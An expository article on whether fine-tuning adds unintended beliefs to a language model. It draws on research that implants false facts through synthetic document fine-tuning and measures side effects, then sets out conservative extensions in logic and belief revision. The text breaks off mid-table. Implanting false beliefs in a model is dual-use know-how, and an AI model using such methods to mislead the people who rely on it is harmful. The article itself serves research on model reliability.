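# Whether fine-tuning adds unintended beliefs or consequences to a model's original knowledge

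## What fine-tuning changes, and what it would mean for it to add nothing more

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples or documents. Companies and researchers use it to give a language model new facts, a specialist skill or a particular style of answering. This usually works, but the model may also pick up beliefs or habits that nobody intended and that neither its earlier knowledge nor the new material supports. Showing that this has not happened is harder than showing that the training worked.

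### Weights and training

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It calculates these probabilities using large grids of numbers called weights. The model's knowledge is spread across these weights rather than stored as separate entries. If it completes a cake recipe with "350 °F", that is because a great many weights together make "350" the likely continuation, and many of the same weights also contribute to its answers about tax law.

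Pretraining sets the weights. An optimisation procedure works through an enormous body of general text and adjusts them, step by step, so that the tokens that really come next get a higher probability. Fine-tuning continues from there on far less text. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write its goal as making the following sum as large as possible, over all training examples (x, y) and all positions t in the text y:

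∑ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

This is the log-probability of each training token given everything before it. Every term comes from the training set, so unless developers add further terms or mix in other text, nothing in the formula keeps the model's answers to other questions from changing.

Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. For GPT-3, the 175-billion-weight model that Hu and colleagues had in mind, that meant storing a new 350-gigabyte copy for every task. Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the old weights frozen and trains a small addition to them. Take a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, k columns), so that an input x to that layer now gives

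h = W₀x + BAx

The rank r is small. A square matrix 12,288 wide has about 151 million weights, while B and A together have about 98,000 when r = 4. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the old model, and subtracting BA later restores it.

Freezing the old weights does not guarantee that old knowledge is preserved. The network adds BAx to the frozen weights' output for every input to the layer, whether the text is about cakes or tax law, and the model's answer depends on the sum.

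The cake example comes from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which used LoRA to train a model on machine-written documents in which cakes bake at 450 °F instead of the usual 350 °F. Training on many synthetic documents that all presuppose a chosen claim is called synthetic document fine-tuning. A false claim is useful here because the model cannot already have held it. "Old knowledge" here means whatever the model held just before this run, including anything from earlier fine-tuning.

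### What it means for a model to believe something

We can only tell whether the model now believes that cakes bake at 450 °F if "belief" has a testable definition. As a working definition, a model believes a claim if it asserts the claim, uses it in related tasks and maintains it when challenged. This definition leaves out inner experience. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) takes a similar approach from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we might as well call a raccoon's stored information a belief, since we use the ordinary logic of belief to predict the animal's behaviour from it.

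Assertion is easy to check by asking the model what temperature to set. To check use, Slocum and colleagues had the model write code for a smart oven and asked it about temperature-related safety protocols in commercial bakeries, without mentioning the taught claim. To check how it responded to challenge, they told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They also had a second model argue against it over four turns. While reasoning at length, one model brought up 350 °F unprompted, acknowledged that this was common advice, and still settled on 450 °F.

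Only the challenge test detects when a model uses a claim but doesn't hold to it under pressure. Slocum and colleagues found that a model given the false claim only in its prompt will often use it in tasks, then drop it when someone pushes back. A model's confidence in a claim is also a poor substitute for this test. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) estimated each claim's stability, meaning how well support for it survives when it is considered alongside the model's other commitments. Among claims to which a model gave similar probability, the less stable ones shifted more under conversational challenge in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject area.

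Whether "belief" is a useful word for a language model depends a good deal on the model. The models that Hase and colleagues tested in 2021 had around 100 million weights and answered paraphrases of the same question consistently less than 70% of the time. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) found that, for highly capable models, an observer can infer a single hidden quantity, a degree of belief, from some of a model's outputs and use it to predict the model's responses to new prompts. The behavioural definition of belief requires little more than that.

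A definition based on behavior has a weakness, because a model that believes a claim and a model that goes along with it can behave alike. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) faced this problem in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* They trained models to act on any fact placed in a special tag in the prompt, then rewarded them for doing so without mentioning the tag. They warn that this reward may have taught the models to keep quiet about the source without deepening the belief, so they also looked at the models' internal activity, as Slocum and colleagues had. Internal activity is useful evidence but a poor basis for a definition. A classifier reading it could tell most of Slocum and colleagues' implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge, but the difference it detected may come merely from the odd wording of the synthetic documents.

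A much stricter standard is also possible. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes plain belief, which is high confidence in a claim relative to its alternatives, from belief⁺. A model has belief⁺ in a claim only if it also believes everything that follows from the claim and nothing that contradicts it. By that standard, a model that gives 450 °F in every kitchen but overlooks one remote implication has no belief⁺ about baking. This is too strict for tracking what a real model has gained, because real cases are often partial. For example, a model that Slocum and colleagues trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

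### Four kinds of change

Put the model from before the cake training next to the model from after it. The differences between them fall into four kinds.

The first is the *taught claim*, however it is worded, and the loss of the 350 °F figure it replaces. This also includes the supporting details taught with the claim. Slocum and colleagues based their training documents on a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. One of their sample training conversations attributes a perfect dark crust to the higher heat, so if the model later talks about dark crusts, it got them from the fine-tuning data.

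*Supported consequences* follow from the old knowledge and the new training content together. For example, the model already knew that ovens wear out faster when they run hotter. If it then learns that cakes need 450 °F, it follows that bakeries should expect shorter oven lifetimes and bigger maintenance budgets. The training documents need not mention maintenance, and the old model had no reason to raise its estimate. Slocum and colleagues rightly count such a revised estimate as a sign that the model has absorbed the claim, since a person who accepted the claim would revise it too. It is not always this clear which consequences are supported. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, the year might change length, or some other mechanism might keep it the same, depending on which other beliefs one holds fixed. That is partly why Slocum and colleagues described the surrounding world in such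 detail.

An *unsupported change* is one that does not follow from the old knowledge and the new content taken together. It need not involve a false statement. In their appendix, Slocum and colleagues describe a model that had learned a false story about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When asked what to consider in choosing a healthcare policy career, the model brought up Relyvrio. The equivalent for the cake model would be giving baking tips in a reply about home insurance. Mixing ordinary web text into the training and putting a special marker before each synthetic document made these off-topic mentions much rarer, but the trained models still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original did. Another unsupported change would be a general tendency to state falsehoods. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues found in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) that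 training on harmless wrong answers had a broad effect of this kind for some subjects, including cooking.

Sutradhar and Roger measured a less obvious change by training 25 models, each on synthetic documents about a single false fact, and then asking them whether various things were real or fictional. These included 24 things the researchers had invented, such as a mineral called orrenite and the Ondari River. For the invented things, the average probability of "real" rather than "fictional" as the next word rose from 0.008 in the original model to 0.343 after training. For real things it changed little (0.946 before, 0.963 after), so the models had not simply become confused by the question.

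A rise from under 1% to 34.3% looks like far too much to base on one unrelated fact. A model that takes the documents at face value has learned that its picture of the world has gaps, which may give it a little reason to be less sure that an unfamiliar name is made up. But that reason doesn't apply to famous fictions such as Hogwarts, where the figure also rose, from 0.2% to 6.3%. Still, 34.3% is below one half, and it measures a leaning towards one word with the model's reasoning switched off. By the definition above, it doesn't show that any of these models believes the Ondari River exists.

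The remaining kind is *lost knowledge*, which is knowledge or ability that disappears though the lesson gave no reason for it to go. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, report that some models partly lost the ability to end a reply. The answer would start out fine, then trail off into random tokens or something like a stray web page. The rate could reach 2 to 10% for gpt-oss-120b, while Kimi K2.5 hardly did this at all. Scores on general benchmarks also dropped. Lost knowledge and unsupported change can occur together, because a model that has lost a fact may invent a replacement. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) notes that fine-tuning often makes models less factual and more prone to such inventions, especially when the training material is new knowledge.

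Hase and colleagues sorted test questions in a similar way in 2021. After changing a model's answer to "A viper is a vertebrate", they tested paraphrases of the sentence, claims it entails ("A viper has a brain"), related but logically independent claims ("A viper is venomous"), and random claims ("Chile is a country"). Only the answers to the first two sets should change with the edit. In their small models, the edits revealed many nonsensical dependencies, where changing one belief also changed an unrelated one.

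### Showing that there are no unsupported changes

Let K be the model's beliefs before training, excluding any that the training material directly displaces (350 °F in the example). Let T be the content of the training material, and K* the model's beliefs after training. An unsupported belief is a member of K* that the model did not hold before training and that does not follow from K and T together. Training can also change behaviour without adding a belief, as with a habit of bringing up cakes. To show that fine-tuning added nothing more, someone would therefore have to show that, for every possible prompt, each difference between the old and new models' answers is explained by the taught claim, a supported consequence or a loss. Losses do not count as additions, so a model could forget half the chemistry it knew and still have gained nothing unsupported.

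Testing whether a model learned the intended lesson is comparatively easy, because the tester knows what to ask. A few dozen questions about oven temperatures, some baking tasks and some arguments are enough. Showing that the model learned nothing unsupported along with the lesson is harder, because that claim covers every possible prompt. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different prompts of just ten tokens, and real conversations run to thousands. Even a million good answers would not prove the claim, since a single bad answer to another prompt would refute it. Each prompt also needs to be tried more than once, because models normally pick their words partly at random and may answer differently the next time.

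Testers therefore have to choose their questions based on where they expect problems. After fine-tuning a model on text about cakes, they would think to check bread, pizza and perhaps other temperatures, but few would think to check whether the model still doubts that a made-up river exists. Sutradhar and Roger also gave their models three standard tests, covering exam questions from many subjects, graduate-level science and school mathematics. Every score was within noise of the original model's, so these tests alone would not have revealed any side effects.

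After finding a difference between the two models' answers, someone must also decide whether it has support. Suppose the model's estimate of a bakery's oven maintenance doubles. Some increase is right, but comparing the answers won't show whether an extra 100 °F justifies a doubling, because that depends on facts about ovens. Mathematicians establish claims about infinitely many cases by proof instead of checking each one. Such a proof here would need an exact account of what it means for one statement to follow from others.

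## The exact standard in logic: conservative extension, and when it can be checked

In logic, a statement follows from other statements if it is true in every possible situation where they are all true. For example, "The Fiat outside has an engine" follows from "Every car has an engine" and "The Fiat outside is a car".

A *theory* is a set of statements together with everything that follows from them. People usually write down a short list of axioms, the starting statements, and leave the consequences implicit. The *signature* of a theory is the set of names, predicates and relations it uses, such as "car" or "has part". It excludes words like "every" and "not", which belong to the logic itself.

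Formally, each "situation" is an *interpretation*, which consists of a collection of things and, for each word in the signature, a choice of which things (or pairs of things) the word applies to. Logicians call an interpretation a *model* of a theory if all the theory's statements are true in it. This sense of "model" is unrelated to language models. A statement α follows from a theory T, written T ⊨ α, when α is true in every model of T. In first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, a statement follows from a theory exactly when it has a finite proof from the theory's axioms.

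### Two forms of the definition

Suppose someone adds axioms to an old theory T₁, perhaps with new words in them, and call the enlarged theory T₂. In the *proof form* of the definition, T₂ is a conservative extension of T₁ if it has no new consequences in the old vocabulary. That is, for every statement α in the signature of T₁:

if T₂ ⊨ α, then T₁ ⊨ α

T₂ can have any number of new consequences about its new words. The *model form* of the definition instead requires that every model of T₁ expands to a model of T₂. Expanding a model means choosing what the new words apply to, without changing the model's objects or what the old words apply to.

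The model form implies the proof form, and *Inseparability and Conservative Extensions of Description Logic Ontologies* (Botoeva, Konev and colleagues, 2016) gives a short proof. Suppose α uses only old words and follows from T₂. By the model form, any model M of T₁ can be expanded to a model M′ of T₂, and α is true in M′. The old words apply to the same things in M and M′, so α is also true in M. Since M could be any model of T₁, α already followed from T₁. The reverse can fail, because a theory's language may be too weak to describe some differences between models.

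Conservative extensions also preserve consistency. An inconsistent theory has no models, so every statement follows from it, including absurdities in the old vocabulary such as "some car is not a car". If T₂ were inconsistent, this absurdity would follow from it and, by the proof form, from T₁ as well. So if T₁ is consistent, T₂ must be too. Mathematicians rely on this when they enlarge a theory they trust. For example, von Neumann–Bernays–Gödel set theory adds classes to standard set theory but proves nothing about sets that standard set theory cannot already prove.

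### Why a definition adds nothing

The simplest conservative extension is a definition. Suppose T₁ is a theory about cakes and ovens, and we add the term *furnace cake*, defined as a cake that bakes above 400 °F. This addition has no new consequences in the old vocabulary, as the following argument shows.

1. Let α be any statement in the old words that does not follow from T₁.
2. Then α is false in some model M of T₁.
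3. The term "furnace cake" has no meaning in M yet. Let it apply to exactly those things in M that are cakes and bake above 400 °F.
4. Neither α nor any axiom of T₁ contains the new term, so the axioms are all still true and α is still false.
5. The definition is true as well, because of the choice in step 3. So M is now a model of T₂ in which α is false, and α does not follow from T₂.

Anything that did not follow before the definition was added still does not follow. Steps 3 to 5 work for any model of T₁, so the extension is also conservative in the model form.

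The defined term must not already appear in T₁. If T₁ already had an axiom that every furnace cake contains yeast, the same "definition" would imply that every cake baked above 400 °F contains yeast, which is a new claim about cakes. The definition also can't use the term in its own description, or step 3 would be circular.

Accepting the definition of "furnace cake" therefore gives a person no new reason to believe anything about cakes or ovens, however useful the term may be. The claim that cakes bake at 450 °F, by contrast, is about cakes and ovens themselves, and it contradicts what the language model believed.

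### Description logics and SNOMED CT

Much of the research on checking conservative extensions concerns ontologies. *Interpolation in Knowledge Representation* (Jung and Knorr, 2025) describes an ontology as a formal specification of the concepts in some domain and the relations between them. One of the largest is SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary that hospitals can use in electronic patient records. It has more than 300,000 terms for symptoms, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and so on. Botoeva and colleagues imagine someone adding 50 new concepts to it and wanting to be sure that the unrelated parts keep their meaning. This is very close to the problem with fine-tuning, where a small addition to a large body of knowledge may have consequences somewhere that nobody thought to look. But an ontology is much easier to check than a neural network, because all its axioms are written out.

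Ontologies are usually written in a *description logic*. Description logics are mostly weaker than first-order logic and easier for computers to reason in, and they are the basis of OWL, the standard ontology language of the web. A description logic has names for concepts (Plant) and relations (eats), and ways to combine them into longer descriptions. An axiom C ⊑ D means that every C is a D.

| Notation | Meaning | Example |
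|---|---|---|
| C ⊓ D | both C and D | Food ⊓ Plant: food that is a plant |
| ∃r.C | related by r to at least one C | ∃eats.Plant: eats some plant |
| ∀r.C | related by r to nothing but Cs | ∀eats.Plant: eats only plants |
| C ⊔ D | C or D | Plant ⊔ Animal: a plant or an animal |
| ¬C | not C | ¬Plant: anything but a plant |
| ⊤, ⊥ | everything, nothing | ∃eats.⊤: eats something |

The language ALC has all of these, while the smaller language EL has only "and", "some" and ⊤. In Jung and Knorr's example, EL can express the axiom that a car with an electric motor is an electric car. The axiom that every prime mover is a diesel engine, a gas engine or an electric motor requires ALC because it uses "or". SNOMED CT needs only EL or a slight extension of it.

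### "Nothing new" depends on the questions

A small example from Botoeva and colleagues has three old axioms:

- Human ⊑ ∃eats.⊤ (every human eats something)
- Plant ⊑ ∃grows_in.Area (every plant grows in some area)
- Vegetarian ⊑ Healthy (everything vegetarian is healthy)

"Vegetarian" here describes what someone eats and not the person eating it. Now add two axioms with one new word, "food":

- Human ⊑ ∃eats.Food (every human eats some food)
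- Food ⊓ Plant ⊑ Vegetarian (food that is a plant is vegetarian)

Take a human who eats only plants. By the added axioms, this person eats some food, the food must be a plant, and so it is vegetarian. Hence:

Human ⊓ ∀eats.Plant ⊑ ∃eats.Vegetarian

The extended axioms imply that a human who eats only plants eats something vegetarian. This statement doesn't use the new word "food", so it is in the old vocabulary. But it doesn't follow from the old axioms, which allow a world with one human who eats one plant, where the plant grows in some area and nothing is vegetarian. The extension is therefore not conservative. Combined with the old axiom about health, it also implies that a human who eats only plants eats something healthy.

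Each added axiom would have been harmless without the other. If we add only that every human eats some food, we can expand any old model by counting everything as food. If we add only that plant food is vegetarian, we can expand any old model by counting nothing as food. Someone who checked each axiom separately against the old ontology would therefore have approved both and missed the new consequence.

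All five axioms are also in EL, which cannot express "only". If the questions must be in EL too, the same extension *is* conservative. To prove this, Botoeva and colleagues take any model of the old axioms, with nothing in it counted as food yet, and give every human one extra thing to eat. This thing is food and has no other properties, so it isn't a plant, and both added axioms are true. The addition doesn't affect which of the original things fit an EL description in the old words, because such descriptions can only require things to be present, and each human was already eating something with at least as many properties as the extra item. So any EL statement that was false of the original things is still false of them. The proof fails if the language includes "only", because a human who used to eat only plants now eats something else as well.

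Whether an extension adds "nothing new" therefore depends on what questions we can ask, and it can also depend on whether those questions can involve counting. Lutz, Walther and Wolter, in *Conservative Extensions in Expressive Description Logics*, start with an ontology about a university, in which every lecture has a subject. They then add that the introductory lectures on theoretical computer science cover automata theory and complexity theory, and that these are different. In a language with counting, it follows that such a lecture has at least two subjects, which is a new consequence that uses only old words. A language without counting can't express that consequence, so the extension is conservative. Even with counting, the extension is conservative if we consider only the words in the part of the ontology about university employees.

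An example from the same paper, restated here in terms of people instead of abstract symbols, shows why the proof form can hold when the model form fails. The old theory is that everyone has a friend and everyone has a colleague. The addition is that everyone has a friend who is left-handed and a colleague who is not. In a world containing only Ann and Bob, each of whom is the other's only friend and only colleague, Bob would have to be both left-handed and not left-handed for the addition to be true. This model of the old theory therefore has no expansion, and the model form fails. The proof form still holds in ALC, because an ALC statement cannot express whether Ann's friend and Ann's colleague are the same person.

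The model form doesn't depend on a choice of language in this way. According to Botoeva and colleagues, it is equivalent to having no new consequences even in second-order logic, which also allows quantifying over sets and relations.

A set of benchmarks for a language model is a very limited language of questions. For example, the standard tests that Sutradhar and Roger ran did not detect their models' greater tendency to call invented things real. A result of "no change on these tests" therefore depends on the tests as well as the model.

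### How hard the check is

Even a fixed language contains infinitely many statements, but for some languages an algorithm can check whether an extension is conservative and always stop with the correct answer. Computer scientists then call the problem *decidable*. *Did I Damage my Ontology?* (Ghilardi, Lutz and Wolter, 2006) showed that the proof form is decidable for ALC.

Their algorithm reduces the infinitely many statements to a finite number of cases. It starts with the types of thing that could exist under the old axioms. A type is a complete yes-or-no list covering every description that occurs in those axioms (it's a plant, it's not a human, it eats something, and so on). For each type, the algorithm records all the ways a thing of that type could also satisfy the added axioms. It does this first for things considered alone, then for things related to those, and so on. If it finds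 a thing that is possible under the old axioms but cannot satisfy the added ones, the extension is not conservative. There are only finitely many combinations to record, so eventually a round adds nothing new. If no such thing has turned up by then, none exists, and the extension is conservative.

"Finitely many" can still be an enormous number. The problem is *2ExpTime-complete*, which means that an algorithm can solve it in time 2^(2^p(n)), where n is the input's length and p is some polynomial, and that it is as hard as any problem solvable within such a limit. Even with p(n) = n and an input of ten symbols, 2^(2^n) has 309 digits. This bound describes the worst case, and typical inputs may be much easier.

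The length of the added axioms matters far more than the length of the old ontology. Writing |T| for the length of a set of axioms, T₁ for the old ones and T₂ for the added ones alone, Ghilardi and colleagues give the time limit

2^( p(|T₁|) × 2^p(|T₂|) )

This is exponential in the size of the old ontology and doubly exponential in the size of the additions. If we ignore the polynomials, one extra symbol in the added axioms has the same effect as doubling the old ontology. That suits the usual case, where someone makes a small addition to a very large ontology. When the additions are short, Ghilardi and colleagues consider the check not significantly harder than the reasoning that ontology software already does.

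Checking only part of the old vocabulary is harder in the worst case than checking all of it. Ghilardi and colleagues show that the running time can then be doubly exponential in the size of the old ontology as well, even if the only addition is one short axiom. Their proof puts a large set of axioms in the old ontology, each with a condition that keeps it inactive until the short axiom makes that condition true everywhere.

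Researchers have since worked out how much computation the check takes for many other languages. Lutz and colleagues extended the result to ALCQI, which is ALC plus counting (Q) and relations read backwards (I), so a language that has "employed by" also has "employs". In *Conservative Extensions in Horn Description Logics with Inverse Roles*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2020) studied the effect of backward relations on EL. *Separating Data Examples by Description Logic Concepts with Restricted Signatures* (2021) covers additions to ALC that mention a particular individual, such as Germany. In *Conservative Extensions in Guarded and Two-Variable Fragments*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2017) studied first-order logic and parts of it. The table combines their results for the proof form with those that Botoeva and colleagues report for EL.

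| Language | Cost of checking the proof form |
|---|---|
| EL without circular definitions | polynomial time |
| EL | ExpTime-complete (a single exponential) |
| EL with backward relations | 2ExpTime-complete |
| ALC | 2ExpTime-complete |
| ALCQI | 2ExpTime-complete |
| ALC, if the additions name an individual | at least a triple exponential |
| ALCQIO (ALCQI with named individuals) | undecidable |
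| First-order logic with only two variables | undecidable |
| Full first-order logic | undecidable |

"Undecidable" means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every input, though people may still be able to settle particular cases. ALCQIO is part of the web ontology language OWL-DL, so Lutz and colleagues' result means no program can check conservativity for all OWL-DL ontologies.

In first-order logic with only two variables, an algorithm can decide whether any given statement follows from a theory, so a computer can check whether extending the theory has changed the answer to a particular question. But Jung and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always determine whether at least one answer has changed. The gap is milder in EL. Konev, Ludwig and colleagues (2014) note in *The Logical Difference for the Lightweight Description Logic EL* that a computer can answer a single question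 about whether every C is a D in polynomial time, while checking all such questions at once takes exponential time in the worst case.

The model form is harder still. Lutz and colleagues proved it undecidable for ALC, and Botoeva and colleagues report the same for EL, where the proof form is decidable. The survey's proof for ALC uses a puzzle about square tiles with coloured edges. The puzzle is to decide whether copies of a given set of tile designs can fill an infinite grid so that touching edges always match. No algorithm can do this for every set of designs. From any set of designs, one can write an old ontology and an addition such that the extension fails to be conservative exactly when the tiles can fill the grid. The old axioms require every point to have a tile, a neighbour to the right and a neighbour above, with matching colours. The addition can be made true by interpreting its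 new words suitably, except in models where the neighbours form a proper grid. An algorithm for checking the model form would therefore solve the tile puzzle, so no such algorithm exists.

### Witnesses

When an extension is not conservative, Ghilardi and colleagues' method can also produce an example, which they call a *witness*. It is a description in the old vocabulary that something could satisfy before the addition and nothing can satisfy afterwards. In their illustration, a developer has an ontology in which a certain web service takes an integer and an array as inputs. The developer then adds that the service also takes a user ID, and that a user ID is neither an integer nor an array. The witness is

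mywebservice ⊓ ∀input.(integer ⊔ array)

This describes a version of the service whose inputs are all integers or arrays, which was possible before the change but no longer is. An application that assumed these were the only kinds of input might fail. But the developer may have wanted this change. Ghilardi and colleagues leave that judgement to the developer, since logic can show that a consequence is new but not whether anyone intended it.

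In theory, witnesses can be too long for anyone to read. Ghilardi and colleagues construct ALC ontologies whose shortest witnesses are triply exponential in the length of the axioms. In EL, the shortest witness can be doubly exponential. Real ontologies have proved much easier to deal with.

### Comparing versions of real ontologies

Konev and colleagues developed a program called CEX that computes the *logical difference* between two versions of an ontology, which is the set of statements in a chosen vocabulary that follow from one version and not from the other. When the newer version contains the older one and the vocabulary is that of the older version, an empty difference means that the extension is conservative. Ordinary version control compares text, so it reports a difference even if someone only reorders the axioms. Many ontology editors compare structure, such as where each class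 stands in a hierarchy, but the result still depends on how the axioms are written. Konev and colleagues acknowledge that these other comparisons are useful, because two logically equivalent versions can still conflict in their comments or modelling style.

A non-empty logical difference is infinite, so CEX has to summarise it. CEX handles ontologies that are written in EL, with a few additions, and have no circular definitions. In such ontologies, every difference contains a simpler one of the form "every A is a C" or "every C is an A", where A is a single term. CEX can therefore go through the terms one at a time and list those involved in a difference.

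To check statements of the form "every A is a C", the program compares what an A must be like under each version of the axioms. Checking "every C is an A" is harder because there are infinitely many possible descriptions C. Roughly, the program constructs the most specific description that does not make something an A under one version, then checks whether that description makes something an A under the other. If it doesn't, no vaguer description will. Both procedures take polynomial time.

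*Logical Difference Computation with CEX2.5*, by Konev, Ludwig and Wolter, reports tests of a later version of the program on 71 successive versions of the US National Cancer Institute's thesaurus and three of SNOMED CT. On an ordinary desktop computer with 4 GiB of memory, comparing two consecutive versions of SNOMED CT took 683 seconds on average, or 1,028 seconds if the program also produced examples of the differences. Over all the experiments, CEX2.5 produced 687,813 examples, with an average length of 5.98 terms and a maximum of 98. A specialist could read most of these examples at a glance, but there are too many to read them all.

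The two running times for SNOMED CT are for questions about individuals, such as whether a patient with certain recorded properties falls under a certain diagnosis. CEX2.5 can also compare answers to database-style queries, which can test whether two relations lead to the same thing. Suppose that in one version of an ontology, every apprentice has a mentor who is both their teacher and their employer. In the other, every apprentice has a teacher and an employer, who may be different people. If "mentor" is outside the chosen vocabulary, only a query that tests whether someone's teacher is also their employer will distinguish the two versions.

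Such cases occurred in practice. For two versions of the cancer thesaurus from December 2003, the program used the simpler questions to find 289 terms whose listed properties had changed. With the database-style queries, it found 1,747. Between the versions of SNOMED CT, it found no additional terms with the database-style queries.

### Cheaper tests and modules

When a full check is too slow or impossible, a simpler test can sometimes prove that an addition is safe. The test is whether each added axiom is true, whatever the old words mean, when every new word applies to nothing. If so, the extension is conservative in the model form, since we can expand any old model by leaving the new words empty. Ontology researchers call this property *locality*. According to Botoeva and colleagues, testing for it is no harder than ordinary reasoning, even in languages where the model form is undecidable.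 A syntactic version of the test takes even less computation because it relies on fixed rules about the form of the axioms, such as the rule that "C and D" is empty if C is.

This works for an earlier stage of the web service ontology. The original axiom was just that every web service has a provider, an input and an output. The developer then added that "my web service" is a web service that takes an integer and an array, and that no integer is an array. If nothing counts as "my web service", an integer or an array, both additions are automatically true, so they pass.

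The test uses only the additions and the list of words they share with the old ontology. If the additions pass, they are safe for every ontology that shares no other words with them, including future versions of the present one. Someone adding 50 concepts to SNOMED CT can therefore examine just the new axioms and ignore the 300,000 old terms.

Passing this test proves that an extension is conservative, but failing it leaves the question open, because many harmless additions also fail. "Every human eats some food" fails because, if nothing is food, the axiom is true only in a world without humans. In the vegetarian example that failure is a reasonable warning, but the axiom would be harmless without the axiom paired with it. Even the definition of "furnace cake" fails, because if nothing is a furnace cake, the definition implies that no cake bakes above 400 °F.

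Locality also gives a way to extract a *module*, a part of an ontology that preserves everything the whole ontology implies about certain words. Lutz and colleagues' university ontology has five axioms:

- Every lecture has a subject and a lecturer who gives it.
- Every introductory course in theoretical computer science is a lecture.
- Every lecturer is a professor or a teaching assistant.
- Every lecturer has a university as an employer.
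- Universities employ only academics and administrators.

To build a module for the word "lecturer" with the procedure that Botoeva and colleagues describe, we treat every other word as empty and look for axioms that this doesn't make automatically true. The axiom about professors and teaching assistants would mean that there are no lecturers, so we add it to the module and stop treating its words as empty. We add the axiom about lecturers' employers for the same reason, which brings in "university" and "employed by". The last axiom would now mean that universities employ nobody, so we add it too. We leave out both axioms about lectures, which are still automatically true because no axiom in the module uses the word "lecture". The three axioms in the module imply everything that the full ontology implies about lecturers in the module's vocabulary.

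## When the new content says something about the old subject matter, or contradicts it

Strict conservativity is too strong a requirement for most fine-tuning, because teaching a model almost any fact violates it. Suppose a theory has words for Leeds, bakeries and ovens, but doesn't imply that the oldest bakery in Leeds has three ovens. Adding that statement as an axiom gives the theory a new consequence in its old vocabulary, so the extension is not conservative. This holds whether or not the statement is true or anyone cares about it.

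Adding definitions, or statements that the old theory already implied, is still conservative. Under this standard, a company could teach a model new terms but not new facts.

### What the old theory and the new content support together

The definition of an unsupported belief already uses a weaker standard, which counts the new content as part of the starting point. Let T now be the old theory and D the content of the training data, and write Cn(X) for everything that follows from a set of statements X. After training, the model may believe anything in

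Cn(T ∪ D)

and nothing more. Logicians call this set the *expansion* of T by D, written T + D. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes it as the smallest logically closed set that contains both.

An example adapted from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, shows what the standard allows. Suppose T contains three statements:

- All European swans are white.
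- The bird caught in the trap is a swan.
- Sweden is part of Europe.

The training data adds that the bird comes from Sweden. T and D together imply that the bird is white, though neither does alone. A model that concludes this has drawn a supported consequence. If it also concludes that the bird is female, it has gone beyond what T and D support.

The standard only limits what a model may add to its beliefs. If a model learns where the bird comes from but never works out its colour, it has missed an inference without adding an unsupported belief.

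### When the new content contradicts the old

Now suppose that T contains all four statements about the swan, and someone looks in the trap and finds that the bird is not white. T and D contradict each other, so everything follows from them together, even the existence of the invented Ondari River:

1. The bird is white (from T).
2. So either the bird is white or the Ondari River exists (from 1).
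3. The bird is not white (from D).
4. So the Ondari River exists (from 2 and 3).

The expansion T + D now contains every statement in the language, so the weaker standard no longer rules anything out. This happens whenever a developer teaches a model something that conflicts with its earlier beliefs, such as that cakes bake at 450 °F.

We have to delete more than the one statement that D denies. If we remove only "the bird is white" from T, the other four statements still imply it, so we have to remove at least one of them too. We could give up the rule about swans, or decide that the bird isn't a swan, or that it isn't from Sweden, or that Sweden isn't in Europe. Gärdenfors argues that logic gives no reason to prefer any of these. If we give up the rule, we still have to decide what to keep of it, such as "all European swans except this one are white" or "all European swans except some of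 the Swedish ones are white".

### The AGM postulates

The study of how to make such choices is called *belief revision*. Its standard theory, AGM, is named after the initials of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who presented it in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). AGM represents beliefs as a logically closed theory T. Revising T with a new statement D gives a new theory, T ∗ D. A rational revision must satisfy six basic postulates.

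| Postulate | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | T ∗ D = Cn(T ∗ D) | The result includes everything that follows from it |
| Success | D ∈ T ∗ D | The result includes the new statement |
| Inclusion | T ∗ D ⊆ T + D | The result includes nothing beyond what T and D support together |
| Vacuity | If ¬D ∉ T, then T ∗ D = T + D | If there is no conflict, nothing is lost |
| Consistency | If D is consistent, so is T ∗ D | A possible new statement never leads to contradiction |
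| Extensionality | If D and D′ are logically equivalent, T ∗ D = T ∗ D′ | Only the content of the new statement matters, not its wording |

*Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (Camargo, 2026) states the weaker standard, Inclusion, as the requirement that after revision no agent believes more than the old beliefs, the new one and everything that follows from these. If the new belief D contradicts the old beliefs T, Inclusion permits any belief at all, because a contradiction implies every statement. Two further postulates govern revision by "D and E" together.

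The usual way to revise T is to remove statements from it until it no longer implies that D is false, then add D and draw the consequences. The hard part is deciding what to remove.

### Two equally small revisions

*Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages* (Parikh, 1999) gives a simple case where nothing determines which old belief to give up. Someone believes that one country, Saturnia, is hot and another, Urania, is cold, and then learns that the two have very similar climates. If every country is either hot or cold, there are four possible combinations.

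| Saturnia | Urania | Fits the old beliefs | Fits the new information | Old beliefs overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | cold | yes | no | 0 |
| hot | hot | no | yes | 1 |
| cold | cold | no | yes | 1 |
| cold | hot | no | no | 2 |

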